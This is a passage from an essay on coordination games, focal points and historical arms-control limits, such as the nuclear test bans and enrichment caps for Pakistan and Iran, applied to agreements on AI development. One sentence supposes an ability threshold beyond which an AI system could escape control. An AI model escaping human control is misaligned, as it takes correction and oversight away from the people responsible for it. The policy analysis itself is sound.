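This change in reasoning can prevent a match even if both sides are willing to compromise. Suppose X is better for player B and Y is better for player A. If each expects the other to go for the larger prize, each gives way, so A chooses X and B chooses Y. If each expects the other to give way, A chooses Y and B chooses X. Either way, their choices don't match. One student whose team stood to gain four cents more from X wrote that "for 4ct one can also give in", predicted that the other team would think so too, and recommended X, which would work only if the other team did give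 in.

Economists call this level-*k* reasoning, where *k* is the number of steps a player thinks ahead. In this game, two players who both follow their payoffs and think the same number of steps ahead always fail to coordinate. The alternative is team reasoning, in which each player looks for a rule that would work if both followed it. "Choose the obvious label" is such a rule, but a player has to believe the other is also looking for one.

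AI developers who prefer different limits could run into the same problem. One company might want to define a dangerous model by the amount of computation used to train it, and another by its score on a test of biological knowledge. If each adopted the other's definition as a concession, they would still have two definitions. Companies can avoid this by talking, which the players in these experiments could not do. The results apply more directly to questions that a negotiation leaves unsettled, such as how to treat a new training method that neither definition covers.

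### What restores coordination

A more conspicuous label improves coordination somewhat. Rojo Arjona, Sitzia and Zheng (2022), in *Overcoming coordination failure in games with focal points*, showed 210 participants pies with one red slice and one, two, six or ten white slices. The red slice stood out more as the number of white ones grew. When all the payoffs were equal, the chance that players' choices matched rose from 58 percent with one white slice to 85 percent with ten.

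They also tried games in which the players preferred different outcomes. In the game with the sharpest conflict, matching on red paid one player 15 and the other 6, and matching on one of the white slices paid the reverse. As white slices were added, the share choosing red rose from 54 percent to 72 percent, but the chance of a match rose only from 49 percent to 57 percent. A majority for the obvious choice does not produce many matches unless it is very large. If 72 percent of each side choose red, both players do so only about half the time.

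A prominent option can also make coordination harder. In another game, matching on red paid each player 10, but matching on one particular white slice paid each of them 11. When that was the only white slice, nearly everyone chose it, and the chance of a match was 93 percent. With ten white slices, 27 percent chose red and the chance of a match fell to 59 percent. Red had become a rival focal point even though the players' interests did not conflict. A famous number that is slightly wrong for its purpose could have the same effect on an AI agreement if some parties move to a better measure while others stay with the familiar one.

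Experience with easy cases seems to help people coordinate on harder ones. In a further experiment, Rojo Arjona and colleagues showed all four pies to each of 98 participants. They chose red more often than the original participants had, even when the pie had only two slices. In the sharpest game, 66 percent chose red on that pie, compared with 54 percent of the original participants. They probably learned from the pies with many slices that choosing the odd one out was a good way to coordinate, and then applied the lesson to the other pies. States that had already cooperated on a clear limit might similarly find it easier to agree on a less clear one, though a laboratory experiment lasting a few minutes is weak evidence for that.

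The form of the game also affects how often players coordinate. Isoni and colleagues replaced the choice between labels with a bargaining task, in which two players claimed valuable discs and got paid only if they didn't both claim the same disc. Rojo Arjona and colleagues report that unequal payoffs still made agreement harder, but less so than in the experiments by Crawford and colleagues. Isoni and colleagues later varied how much the players knew about the payoffs, which made little difference. Penczynski and colleagues split each prize into a shared part and a private part. They found that players matched more often when the shared part was very prominent, although disagreement over the rest still caused failures.

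Coordination can remain difficult even when people play repeatedly. *Normative conflict and history dependence in repeated coordination games* (2018) reports an experiment in which people played games with no fixed end. They could reach an outcome that was both fair and efficient when the payoffs were equal, but when the payoffs were unequal, fairness and efficiency favored different outcomes and coordination became difficult. Two AI powers in a long relationship might therefore have many chances to agree and still not know which agreement to choose.

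A third party can supply an answer when the parties lack one. In one of Schelling's puzzles, a man who has lost $16 offers the finder $2, but the finder wants half. They must write down their claims separately, and they get nothing if the claims add up to more than $16. Before they write, a respected mediator suggests $11 for the owner and $5 for the finder. All fifteen respondents, eight as owners and seven as finders, followed the suggestion.

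Later experiments with recommendations had more mixed results. Cason and Sharma found that people followed recommendations more reliably when their partner was a computer that always obeyed, so some of the reluctance to follow must come from doubt about whether the other person will. An AI inspector whose past rulings everyone had obeyed would have an advantage over a new one with better instruments. Bone and colleagues found that recommendations also had less influence when a different outcome would have given the players more in total.

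### When nobody knows where the danger begins

All these experiments concern lines that people choose. The danger itself may also have a threshold, such as a level of ability beyond which an AI system could escape control, and nobody knows where it is. Barrett and Dannenberg studied this kind of problem in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012). Their subject was climate tipping points, but their game applies to any shared danger that restraint can avert.

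Ten players each received twenty chips, ten worth 10 cents and ten worth €1. They could keep the chips or contribute them to a common pool, and every contributed chip paid 5 cents to each member of the group. If the pool held fewer than 150 chips at the end, everyone lost €15. The players could propose a target and pledge an amount beforehand, but the pledges were not binding.

If everyone plans to give fifteen chips, the group will just reach the threshold of 150. A player who holds back one €1 chip saves 95 cents, after subtracting the lost 5-cent return, but triggers the €15 loss, so nobody has a reason to hold back. If nobody else contributes, one player's twenty chips cannot reach the threshold, so there is no point in giving any. This is a coordination game, and most groups reached the threshold.

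In another version, the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200 chips, with every value equally likely, and the players had to contribute before learning which it was. Within that range, each extra chip cuts the chance of the loss by one percentage point. This is worth 15 cents to the player who contributes it, and the usual return adds another 5. The player therefore gives up €1 to get 20 cents, although the chip is worth €2 to the group as a whole, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation collapsed, and the groups almost always suffered the loss.

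Uncertainty about the size of the loss had no such effect. When groups knew the threshold but the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, they cooperated about as well as when they knew both. For AI, this suggests that parties can cooperate without knowing how bad a catastrophe would be, provided they know what would cause it.

The payoffs also imply that the range of possible thresholds must be narrower than about 16 chips, or roughly 8 on either side of 150, to remove the incentive to hold back. If the range is *w* chips wide and the group has contributed enough to be safe, a player who holds back one €1 chip saves 95 cents but loses an average of €15/*w*. The loss is larger than the saving only when *w* is below 15.8. Reducing the range from 100 chips to 50 would leave each player with nearly the same temptation to hold back, since contributing a €1 chip would still return only 35 cents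 to that player.

In *Sensitivity of collective action to uncertainty about climate tipping points* (2014), Barrett and Dannenberg varied the width of the range in which the threshold could lie, and behaviour changed sharply at a dividing line. Groups often avoided the loss when the range was narrow, but almost never when it was wide. More research on where AI becomes dangerous might therefore help cooperation little until it locates that point quite precisely, and then help a great deal. Nobody can now locate it to within 5 percent on any measure.

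This uncertainty differs from the problem in Hoffman and colleagues' theory, where each enforcer has its own estimate of what a third party did. In the experiments, all the players have the same information, but one more unit of restraint adds too little to each player's safety to justify it. Writing an exact number into a treaty does not change that by itself. It could help if breaking the treaty reliably brought a heavy penalty, because the number would then be a known threshold with a known loss attached. The players in these games had no way to punish each other, so the experiments don't show whether such a penalty would be credible.

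### Precise threats

A penalty deters only if others believe it will be imposed, and the wording of a threat affects whether they do. In one conjoint survey experiment, which randomly varied several features of a scenario to separate their effects, people judged threats made during an international crisis. They found precise threats more credible than vague ones. Threats that leaders justified by appealing to their country's reputation seemed less credible than others. There was little evidence that making a threat in public rather than in private affected its credibility.

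That last result is not evidence against the importance of common knowledge, because respondents judged whether a leader would carry out a threat, not whether other governments would join in.

Precise threats can also be harder to abandon. For many years, American presidents have hinted that they might answer a chemical or biological attack with nuclear weapons. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued that such hints set a "commitment trap". If the attack came anyway, a president might feel forced to use nuclear weapons to avoid looking weak.

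A survey experiment with 1,001 American adults tested whether the public would punish a president who held back from using nuclear weapons. Participants read about a fictional president who learns that North Korea is preparing a chemical attack. In one version he only announces the intelligence. In another he warns of an "overwhelming and devastating" response and says all military options are on the table. In a third he explicitly threatens to use nuclear weapons. North Korea then attacks Okinawa, killing 1,400 Japanese civilians and 650 American troops, and the president orders either a nuclear or a conventional strike.

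When the president responded conventionally, people who had read the vague threat approved of him about as much as people who had read no threat. Approval was clearly lower among those who had read the explicit nuclear threat. The vague threat therefore did not create public pressure on him to use nuclear weapons, and participants who had read it disapproved more if he did use them. Neither threat made people more likely to want a nuclear strike.

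The president faced no penalty for abandoning the vague threat, but an opponent who knows this has less reason to believe the threat. An AI company faces the same trade-off when choosing whether to promise to "take appropriate measures" or to stop training if a model passes a named test. The second promise gives outsiders something definite to hold the company to, so the company may be less willing to make it.

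In a follow-up, people thought a nuclear response only slightly more likely after the explicit threat than after the vague one, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Participants apparently understood both threats in much the same way, including the nuclear hint in the vague one, but held the president to account only for the explicit one. Foreign governments and company investors may not judge broken promises as these respondents did. The president in the story also always used force, since even his milder option was a military strike.

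### When vagueness helps

If unequal payoffs distract people from an obvious answer, hiding the inequality might help them find it. Agranov and Schotter tested this in *Ignorance Is Bliss* (2012). Their players wanted to coordinate, but each player's payoff depended on which outcome they settled on. An announcer who knew what determined the payoffs sent the players a message about it. The players sometimes coordinated better when the message was ambiguous or vague, because it masked how unequal the payoffs were.

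The £5 and £6 game from Norwich shows how vague wording can help players coordinate. Suppose matching on A pays £5 to one player and £6 to the other, matching on B pays the reverse, and an announcer knows which player will do better on A. If the announcer tells them, they face the unequal payoffs that gave a 50 percent chance of a match. If the announcer says only that either player is equally likely to be the favoured one, each expects £5.50 from a match on either label. Neither player then has a reason to prefer B, so both can choose A because it stands out. If they behaved like the students who had equal payoffs of £5, they would match 72 percent of the time and earn an average of £3.96 each instead of £2.75.

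Greater clarity therefore does not always help governments agree. A detailed forecast of what each country would lose under a limit on AI might give every government a reason to hold out for a different limit. Governments that cannot yet tell who will be ahead in five years may find it easier to accept a common rule now.

But the vagueness that helps in this example is about who gains, and the two choices remain clear. If the players could not tell A from B, they would have to guess again. A commitment can therefore be precise about which acts break it while leaving much uncertainty about whom it favours. Diplomats do sometimes blur the forbidden act so that everyone can sign, which may secure an agreement but lead to a later dispute over what counts as a breach. Uncertainty about who gains is also hard to maintain among governments and large companies, which can hire analysts to work out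 what they would lose under a proposed limit.

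## The nuclear test bans

Governments have agreed on three different limits on nuclear weapons testing. A 1963 treaty banned tests in the air, in space and under water. A 1974 treaty capped underground tests at 150 kilotons, the explosive energy of 150,000 tons of TNT. A 1996 treaty bans every nuclear explosion. Because the three treaties set different limits on the same activity, they allow a rare comparison. The comparison is rough, since the Cold War ended between 1974 and 1996 and the last treaty has never come into force.

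### Earthquakes and inspectors

The campaign for a test ban began with fallout from an American hydrogen bomb tested in the Pacific in 1954. The bomb exploded with a force of 15 megatons, nearly twice what the testers expected, and the fallout sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) follows the later negotiations through declassified American documents. In the summer of 1958, scientists from both blocs met in Geneva to work out whether anyone could police a ban. They concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect explosions in the atmosphere down to one kiloton, and 90 percent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. They left it unclear who would staff the posts and who would decide when a suspicious tremor needed an on-site inspection.

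The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain then stopped testing while they negotiated. Their moratorium was about as clear as a rule can be, but no treaty or inspectors backed it. It lasted almost three years. On 30 August 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union announced that it would test again. According to the U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, President Kennedy ordered underground tests on 5 September, after three Soviet explosions. The two sides tested more than 200 weapons during 1961 and 1962. Schelling's theory would predict such a rush, because the parties had no other shared limit to fall back on once they gave up "no tests". But military leaders on both sides had been pressing to resume, so the moratorium might not have lasted much longer anyway.

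A permanent ban needed a way to detect secret underground tests. Explosions and earthquakes both send waves through the ground, and small ones could look alike on a distant seismograph. American tests in late 1958 seemed to show that the problem was worse than the Geneva scientists had thought. American analysts made it look worse than it was by overestimating the number of small earthquakes in the Soviet Union, and their work was so secret that the mistake took years to come to light. The physicist Edward Teller, who ran one of the American weapons laboratories, argued that a cheating country could muffle an explosion. The United States insisted on sending inspectors to look at suspicious tremors.

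Much of the argument came down to how many visits a year they could make. The usual American figure was 20, meant as a 20 percent sample of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory, which implies about 100 such tremors a year. If inspectors chose at random among 100 tremors, some of which were illegal tests, their chance of visiting at least one test site would be:

| Visits a year | One illegal test | Ten illegal tests |
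|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3% | 27% |
| 7 | 7% | 53% |
| 20 | 20% | 90% |

Intelligence reports would have improved these odds by directing inspectors to the most likely sites. But each extra visit adds a little deterrence, and no number of visits stands out as the one to stop at.

Both sides' positions changed accordingly. In 1959 American officials discussed 100 visits a year, and the head of the Atomic Energy Commission thought even that was not quite enough. Kennedy (1963) wrote in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* that the United States had lowered its request from 12 to 20 visits to 8 to 10. By February 1963 it was asking for seven, as TIME's *World Test Ban Chronology* records, and Kennedy was willing to consider five or six. The Soviet offer fell from three to none in 1961, rose to two or three in December 1962, and returned to none in July 1963.

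Informal private talks, held without an interpreter, made things worse by leaving each government with a different idea of what the other had proposed. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, believed that the American negotiator Arthur Dean had offered two to four inspections, and wrote to Kennedy to accept. Dean said he had mentioned eight to ten, only two of which had to be in regions without earthquakes.

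Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that three and seven were both political numbers, each reflecting how much doubt a government would accept. That seems right for the final positions, although the figure of 20 began as a statistical sample. The Soviet Union also had a reason to resist any inspections, since inspectors looking for tests could see other secrets. Khrushchev later wrote that inspectors would have discovered how weak his country was.

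### Air, space and water

When Khrushchev ruled out all inspections in July 1963, the negotiators turned to a ban that left out underground tests, and they finished it in ten days.

Limiting the ban to the three environments suited both sides. Each country could watch for explosions there without sending anyone onto the other's territory. The boundary already existed in nature, so nobody had to negotiate a numerical limit. Banning atmospheric tests also dealt with fallout, the public's main complaint, while the weapons laboratories could keep testing underground.

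However, the same clear and checkable line had been available for years, and it became useful only once both leaders wanted an agreement. The United States proposed versions of it in 1959, 1961 and 1962, but Khrushchev rejected the idea until 1963. By then the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments, the Soviet Union had fallen out with China, and Kennedy had made a conciliatory speech that Khrushchev admired.

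The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain gave up atmospheric testing. France and China never signed the treaty. France carried out 50 more atmospheric tests by the mid-1970s, and China carried out 23 between 1964 and 1980. Both countries understood the rule, but they were still developing their arsenals and did not accept it.

The treaty's only rule about underground tests was that they must not spread radioactive debris beyond the testing country's borders. Debris sometimes leaked out, and the two superpowers accused each other of violations. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for the US Congress, notes that such a leak is a technicality if the treaty's purpose is arms control, but a real violation if its purpose is to protect the environment. Apart from this rule, both countries could test underground as often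 as they liked and at any size. American officials began preparing larger underground tests in the month the treaty was signed, and the total number of tests did not fall.

### The 150-kiloton limit

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) describes how they arrived at that number. The American arms control agency recommended 75 kilotons, and President Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow. Overnight, Nixon's secretary of state heard from Washington that the defense secretary would accept nothing below 150, and the Americans changed their offer before the Soviets had replied.

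Foreign seismic stations could easily detect explosions of any of these sizes. Measuring them was harder. Analysts converted the strength of the waves into a yield, the energy released, with a formula of this kind:

*M* = *A* + *B* log *q* + correction

Here *M* is the seismic magnitude and *q* is the yield in kilotons. *A* and *B* are constants fitted to earlier explosions of known yield, and the correction accounts for differences in the rock under test sites.

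At the time, American experts put the uncertainty of their estimates at a "factor of two". If a country repeatedly tested at exactly 150 kilotons, the treaty limit, 95 percent of the estimates would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons, and half would be above the limit. Under the usual bell curve for such errors, an estimate of 200 kilotons is only about 1.3 times as likely to come from an illegal test of 225 kilotons as from a legal one of 150, so it would be weak evidence of a violation. A country that wanted to be 97.5 percent sure that its rival's estimate would stay under the limit would have had to test at no more than 75 kilotons, half of what the treaty allowed.

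The negotiators knew that bomb designers couldn't predict yields exactly either. They agreed that "one or two slight, unintended breaches per year" would not count as a violation, though either side could ask for consultations about them. They did not say how large a slight breach could be. The Office of Technology Assessment compared the problem to a 55-mile-an-hour speed limit, which police do not enforce at 58. By that standard, an observer would need an estimate of 180 or 190 kilotons to conclude that a violation was likely.

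### How the United States came to accuse the Soviet Union

The larger mistake was in the correction for differences in rock. The rock deep under the Nevada test site is hot and absorbs much of an explosion's energy, while the rock under the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan is cold and transmits it well. A Soviet test therefore looked bigger than an American test of the same yield. The United States had seen this effect in 1965, when it exploded an 80-kiloton device on an Alaskan island and the formula based on Nevada put the yield at 300 kilotons.

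After the 150-kiloton limit took effect in 1976, the Air Force's monitoring centre began reporting Soviet tests well above it. The centre's scientific panel agreed in 1977 that the formula for estimating yield needed a correction, but chose one about half as large as the seismic data suggested, because it did not want to underestimate Soviet tests. Since the formula uses the logarithm of the yield, half the correction that the Alaskan test needed would still have given an estimate of about 155 kilotons, just over the limit and nearly double the test's real size.

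From 1981 to 1990 the American government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. In 1987 a Defense Department official told the Senate that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might "with 95 percent probability" be as large as 300. This was badly misleading, because a 300-kiloton test had only a 1 in 40 chance of being measured at 150 kilotons or less, and the chance that three such tests would all measure that low was about 1 in 64,000.

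Seismologists disputed the charges. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, blamed false claims of cheating on the neglect of geology. The Office of Technology Assessment found that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests had central estimates above 150 kilotons, and that roughly as many American tests did when measured the same way, as one would expect if both countries were keeping to the limit. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designed American warheads and had no obvious interest in defending the Soviet record, reached a similar conclusion.

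One reading near the limit was nearly useless, but 200 readings together were good evidence. An AI treaty that capped training computation might not have this advantage, because few developers can afford the largest training runs and each run may matter a great deal.

President Reagan wanted to measure explosions at the test site with a method called CORRTEX. Technicians lower an electrical cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The expanding shock wave crushes the cable, and the speed at which the cable shortens gives an estimate of the yield. American officials said this would cut the uncertainty to a factor of 1.3, so that 95 percent of estimates for a 150-kiloton test would fall between 115 and 195 kilotons. The Office of Technology Assessment thought seismic methods could do about as well if the Soviet site were properly calibrated.

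The two governments tried both methods together in 1988. In Nevada, CORRTEX put an American test at 155 to 163 kilotons, an apparent American violation, while the Soviet seismic estimate was 140. Sykes and Ekstrom's *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations* puts the matching Soviet test at 113 kilotons based on seismic waves, very close to the on-site figure. The governments then agreed on detailed measurement rules, and the Senate approved the treaty unanimously in September 1990, sixteen years after Nixon signed it.

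On-site measurement narrowed the argument but didn't end it, since half of all tests at exactly 150 kilotons would still measure above that limit. American officials had also raised their standard of proof. In 1974 they considered an uncertainty factor of two good enough. By the late 1980s they wanted 1.3, and many people suspected that they had picked that figure because CORRTEX could achieve it.

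Even so, the limit lasted. Between 1976 and 1990 the United States carried out about 220 underground explosions and the Soviet Union about 278, and neither country renounced the treaty. Hoffman and colleagues' model suggests that a numerical limit should collapse when rivals have private estimates of each other's conduct. This one probably survived because neither side gained much from a test above 150 kilotons, so suspecting the other of cheating gave neither a strong reason to cheat too.

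### Zero

By the early 1990s the main nuclear powers had stopped testing or were about to, and negotiations on a full ban began in Geneva in 1994. The nuclear powers at first wanted to keep very small tests, but they disagreed about how small. The United States proposed a limit equivalent to a few pounds of TNT, while France wanted to allow explosions of a hundred tons or more. Each country's proposal suited its own programme. In August 1995 France and the United States both came out in favour of a limit of zero, and the others followed.

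Zero looks like a focal point because it was the only limit that did not favour any country's laboratory. A small allowance would also have been very hard to police. Seismic estimates of yield get worse below ten kilotons, partly because small explosions don't always pass their energy into the rock efficiently, and a country allowed small tests could have used its active test site to hide larger ones. But there was political pressure too, because countries without nuclear weapons had agreed that May to make the Non-Proliferation Treaty permanent and expected a real test ban in return. Scientific advisers had also told the American government that very small tests would do little to help it maintain its weapons.

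The 1996 treaty bans "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion", but does not define an explosion. The United States interprets this as a ban on setting off a chain reaction that sustains itself. Under this interpretation, a country may still use ordinary explosives to compress plutonium, provided that each splitting atom causes, on average, less than one more to split, so that the reaction dies out. Such "subcritical" experiments release a tiny amount of nuclear energy, so "zero yield" does not literally mean zero. A reaction that sustains itself is physically different in kind from one that dies out, but someone outside the test site has almost no way to tell which occurred.

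Monitoring works well for anything much larger. The treaty's organisation in Vienna runs a worldwide network of more than 300 stations and laboratories, which detected all six of North Korea's declared tests. Burr and Montford wrote in 2003 that tests above one kiloton were detectable with "high probability" in any environment. A country can make a test harder to detect by exploding the device in a large underground cavity, which may make the signal up to 70 times weaker at low frequencies. The Office of Technology Assessment warned in 1988 that under a total ban there would always be some size of explosion below which seismic monitoring could not give high confidence. It thought a government could still accept such a ban if the benefits outweighed whatever a rival might learn from tests too small to detect.

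The treaty allows on-site inspections, but only once it is in force. Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026), a Russian newspaper article on the treaty's thirtieth anniversary, reports that 179 countries have ratified it. It still cannot take effect until several specific countries ratify it, including the United States and China, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The treaty's organisation has continued to prepare for inspections. In November 2026, about 250 experts from more than 60 countries took part in a practice inspection in Namibia, according to Kommersant's *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям* (2026).

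Recent accusations concern tests that the network might miss. *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026) reports that the United States and Russia both threatened in late 2025 to resume testing. President Trump accused Russia and China of testing, which both deny. In August 2026 the UN's disarmament chief warned that any new test could prompt others. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) describes an American experiment with ordinary explosives, meant to improve detection of the muffled tests that China is alleged to be conducting.

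A total ban makes such accusations harder to contain. Under the 150-kiloton limit, the parties had agreed to discuss slight breaches and keep the treaty going. Under a total ban, even the smallest explosion is a full violation, so a government that wants to resume testing can justify it by citing an alleged explosion of a few tons that nobody can confirm or rule out.

### The three lines compared

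| | 1963: no tests in air, space or water | 1974: no tests above 150 kilotons | 1996: no nuclear explosions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Discreteness** | High | Low | High |
| **Salience** | High, because it follows natural boundaries | Low, because 75 or 100 would have served as well | Very high |
| **Precision** | High, except for leaks from underground | Exact number, but "slight" breaches allowed | Clear for ordinary tests, unclear for tiny ones |
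| **Verifiability** | High without inspectors | Poor near the limit | High above about a kiloton, poor for tiny or muffled tests |
| **Completeness** | Low, because testing moved underground | Low, because weapons development continued with smaller tests | High for explosions, though other weapons research continues |

Making a test ban more complete made it harder to verify. The 1963 treaty was easy to verify because it left out the tests that were hard to detect. The 1996 treaty covers those tests, which are now the subject of disputes over compliance. The 150-kiloton limit was neither complete nor easy to verify, yet it held for as long as the two countries kept testing, so an agreement can last despite both weaknesses.

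### Whether states simply took the cheapest limit

A rival explanation is that governments accept whatever limits restrict them least, and that the clarity of the limit hardly matters. Much of the record fits this explanation. In 1963 the American Joint Chiefs of Staff dropped their opposition on condition that an active programme of permitted tests continued. In 1974 the United States doubled its proposed limit from 75 to 150 kilotons because the defense secretary insisted, although monitors could have verified the lower limit. The limit then took almost two years to come into effect, and the United States used the time to test warheads of roughly two to seven times the permitted size. It was giving up little anyway, because very large explosions in Nevada damaged buildings in Las Vegas. Countries with more to lose stayed out, including France and China in 1963 and India in 1996.

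The burden of a limit therefore explains a good deal about who signed and how much they gave up. It explains less about why they chose one light limit over another. In 1995, each nuclear power would have found its own small allowance less burdensome than zero, but they settled on zero. Pressure from other countries may partly explain this, but those countries also needed a demand they could all make together, and "no tests" was the obvious one.

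How much a treaty demanded of each side also fails to predict where disputes arose. The 150-kiloton limit demanded little of either side but produced a decade of accusations, while the ban on atmospheric tests produced disputes mainly about leaks. Van der Vink and Paine attribute the accusations to politics, arguing that officials who opposed a complete ban exaggerated the uncertainty to delay one. Both favoured a test ban, and van der Vink had directed the Office of Technology Assessment's study, so the two works are not independent. But a former Reagan administration official made much the same point in 1988, when he wrote that some colleagues saw CORRTEX's limitations as a virtue because time spent on it would hold off demands for a full ban. Those officials could make their case for so long because some readings kept coming out above the numerical limit. To accuse the Soviet Union of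 testing in the atmosphere, they would have had to point to an explosion that other countries could also detect.

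## Red lines, no-first-use pledges and the chemical weapons ban

The nuclear test treaties were bargains in which every party gave something up. Governments also set limits for each other without a bargain, as when one warns another not to build a bomb. A red line in this sense is a limit that a government announces along with a threat to respond, usually with sanctions or force, if another party crosses it. The threat implies a promise not to act as long as the other party stays behind the line. If the other party doesn't believe that promise, it has little reason to comply.

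### Four weaknesses in a line

Political scientists have often explained crises as tests of resolve, which a government wins by convincing its rival that it is willing to fight. Altman (2015), in *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis*, treats them as contests in which one side draws a line and the other looks for gaps, or things it can take without clearly crossing that line. The second side often uses a fait accompli, seizing a limited gain without permission in the hope that its opponent will accept the loss rather than fight. A fait accompli differs from a threat in the way that snatching a wallet differs from demanding it at gunpoint.

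Red lines are vulnerable when they are arbitrary, imprecise, unverifiable or incomplete. An arbitrary line neither marks a distinct break nor stands out, so an opponent can cross it in steps too small to seem worth a crisis.

In the 1960s Israel promised not to be the first to "introduce" nuclear weapons to the Middle East, but the word was imprecise enough to be read in different ways. In November 1968 American officials negotiating the sale of fighter jets to Israel asked what it meant. They thought that possessing a weapon would count. The Israeli ambassador, Yitzhak Rabin, suggested that a country had not introduced a weapon if it had neither tested nor announced it. The two sides never agreed on a definition, and the United States sold the jets.

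A government that wants to stop another from getting the bomb can choose among several lines, and each has a different weak spot.

| Possible line | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| No nuclear test | Incomplete: the United States dropped the Hiroshima bomb without having tested that design |
| No assembled weapon | Hard to verify, and imprecise if the parts sit ready in separate rooms |
| No enrichment of uranium above a set percentage | Arbitrary |
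| No enrichment plant at all | Small plants are easy to hide, and countries that want reactor fuel object |

Altman's thesis also covers the Berlin blockade of 1948 and 1949. The Soviet Union closed the land routes to West Berlin without attacking the Western garrisons there. Rather than try to force their way through on the ground, the Western allies flew in supplies, which the Soviets could have stopped only by shooting at aircraft. Each side pursued its aims without crossing the other's line. The established view, according to ISSF's introduction to Altman's 2018 article *Advancing Without Attacking*, is that states prevail by signalling resolve, often through brinkmanship.

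### What the record of land grabs shows

The best data on how often states exploit such gaps come from territorial disputes. Altman (2017), in *By fait accompli, not coercion*, counted 112 seizures of territory by fait accompli between 1918 and 2016, but only 13 public threats that persuaded a state to hand territory over. According to the thesis, two-thirds of the land grabs since 1918 targeted a gray area, either an ambiguous stretch of border or an island lying awkwardly between two countries.

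We can't tell from that share how much ambiguity matters without knowing how much of the world's territory is ambiguous. If a tenth of the places a state might seize were ambiguous, an ambiguous place would be 18 times as likely to be seized as a clear one, but only twice as likely if half were. Most land borders are well settled, so the real effect is probably large. But many disputed islands are nearly worthless, and that alone might explain why other states accept their seizure. Altman (2018), in *Is the Fait Accompli the Primary Challenge for Deterrence*, lists 36 island seizures since 1918. Only one, in the Falklands, led to war, and no third country fired a shot to defend the victim in any of them.

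The same data give less support to the fear that opponents will erode a line gradually. States have rarely seized territory from one another in a series of small peacetime steps. The few examples include Germany in the 1930s and the rival claimants to the Spratly Islands. But borders are unusually conspicuous, so erosion may be more common where the line is a numerical threshold.

Altman's later book, described in the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026), extends the data to 175 attempts at conquest up to 2024. Since 1945, states have more often taken a small region and then tried to avoid war, but some misjudged their opponents and started wars anyway. A gap in a red line can therefore do more harm than the act it fails to prohibit, because that act can start a war. An AI developer that trained a model just outside an agreement's terms would likewise be betting that its rivals would rather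 tolerate the model than end the agreement.

Altman does not think clear statements solve the problem. He prefers tripwires, such as the Western troops in Berlin, because a challenger then cannot take even a little ground without attacking someone.

### Five percent for Pakistan

In the 1980s, the American red line for Pakistan was a numerical limit on uranium enrichment. About 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that can sustain a chain reaction, and enrichment raises that share. Most power reactors need 3 to 5 percent, and bomb designers normally want about 90 percent.

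In December 1982 President Reagan told Pakistan's military ruler, General Zia-ul-Haq, which nuclear steps, including assembling or testing a device, would endanger American aid. In 1984 Zia assured the American ambassador that Pakistan would not enrich uranium above 5 percent, and Washington tried to turn this assurance into another red line.

*The United States and the Pakistani Bomb, 1984-1985* (Burr, 2015) uses declassified files to trace the argument over wording. Kenneth Adelman, the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, wanted to threaten explicitly to cut off aid. He warned that vaguer language might lead Zia to expect the aid to continue. The State Department preferred the vaguer language and prevailed. In his letter of September 1984, Reagan told Zia that enrichment above 5 percent would have "the same significance" as the other forbidden steps, but he did not mention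 a cut-off.

Zia's reply in November left out the 5 percent limit, and American officials misremembered it. A White House memo that month and the deputy national security adviser's handwritten notes both gave the figure as 3 percent. A limit of zero would have been easier to remember.

In June 1986 Adelman wrote to the White House that Pakistan had broken the pledge, that Zia had lied about it, and that Pakistan had produced enough highly enriched uranium for at least one device. In his memo, the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Pakistan's Nuclear Weapons Program and US Security Assistance* (1986), he complained that the United States had done nothing except "jawbone" and recommended halting military sales during a three-month review. The National Security Archive's *Arrest of Arshed Pervez Sparked Reagan Administration Debate over Sanctions* (2013) describes a meeting in August 1987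 at which an American under secretary told Zia that enrichment had passed 90 percent. Zia laughed off the charge and said the United States would have to accept his word.

The United States kept giving Pakistan aid because it was sending support through Pakistan to the fighters resisting the Soviet army in Afghanistan. It stopped the aid in October 1990, after the Soviet army had left, when President Bush declined to certify that Pakistan had no nuclear device.

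The 5 percent limit failed mainly because the United States did not want to accept the consequences of enforcing it. The limit was arbitrary, but it was exact, and American intelligence detected the breach. The vague threat made it easier to avoid enforcement, though a precise one might not have changed the outcome. Congress had already passed a law requiring an aid cut-off if a country illegally bought nuclear-weapons materials in the United States, and Reagan declined to apply it after the arrest of a Pakistani buyer in 1987. One congressman complained that the law put so much pressure on an administration that "a national security waiver is virtually inevitable".

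Adelman believed that Zia would have stopped if he had been forced to choose between aid and enrichment. Nobody forced him to, so the case cannot show whether an enforced limit would have held.

### Iran and the climb to 60 percent

A numerical limit did work for a time in Iran. In 2015 Iran agreed with six powers to cap its uranium enrichment at 3.67 percent, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, measured whether it complied. Nothing set 3.67 percent apart from nearby figures, but the other governments accepted the inspectors' readings, which is roughly in line with Hoffman and colleagues' theory. Iran kept to the cap until after the United States left the agreement in 2018. It then enriched to 4.5 percent in 2019, 20 percent in January 2021 and 60 percent that April.

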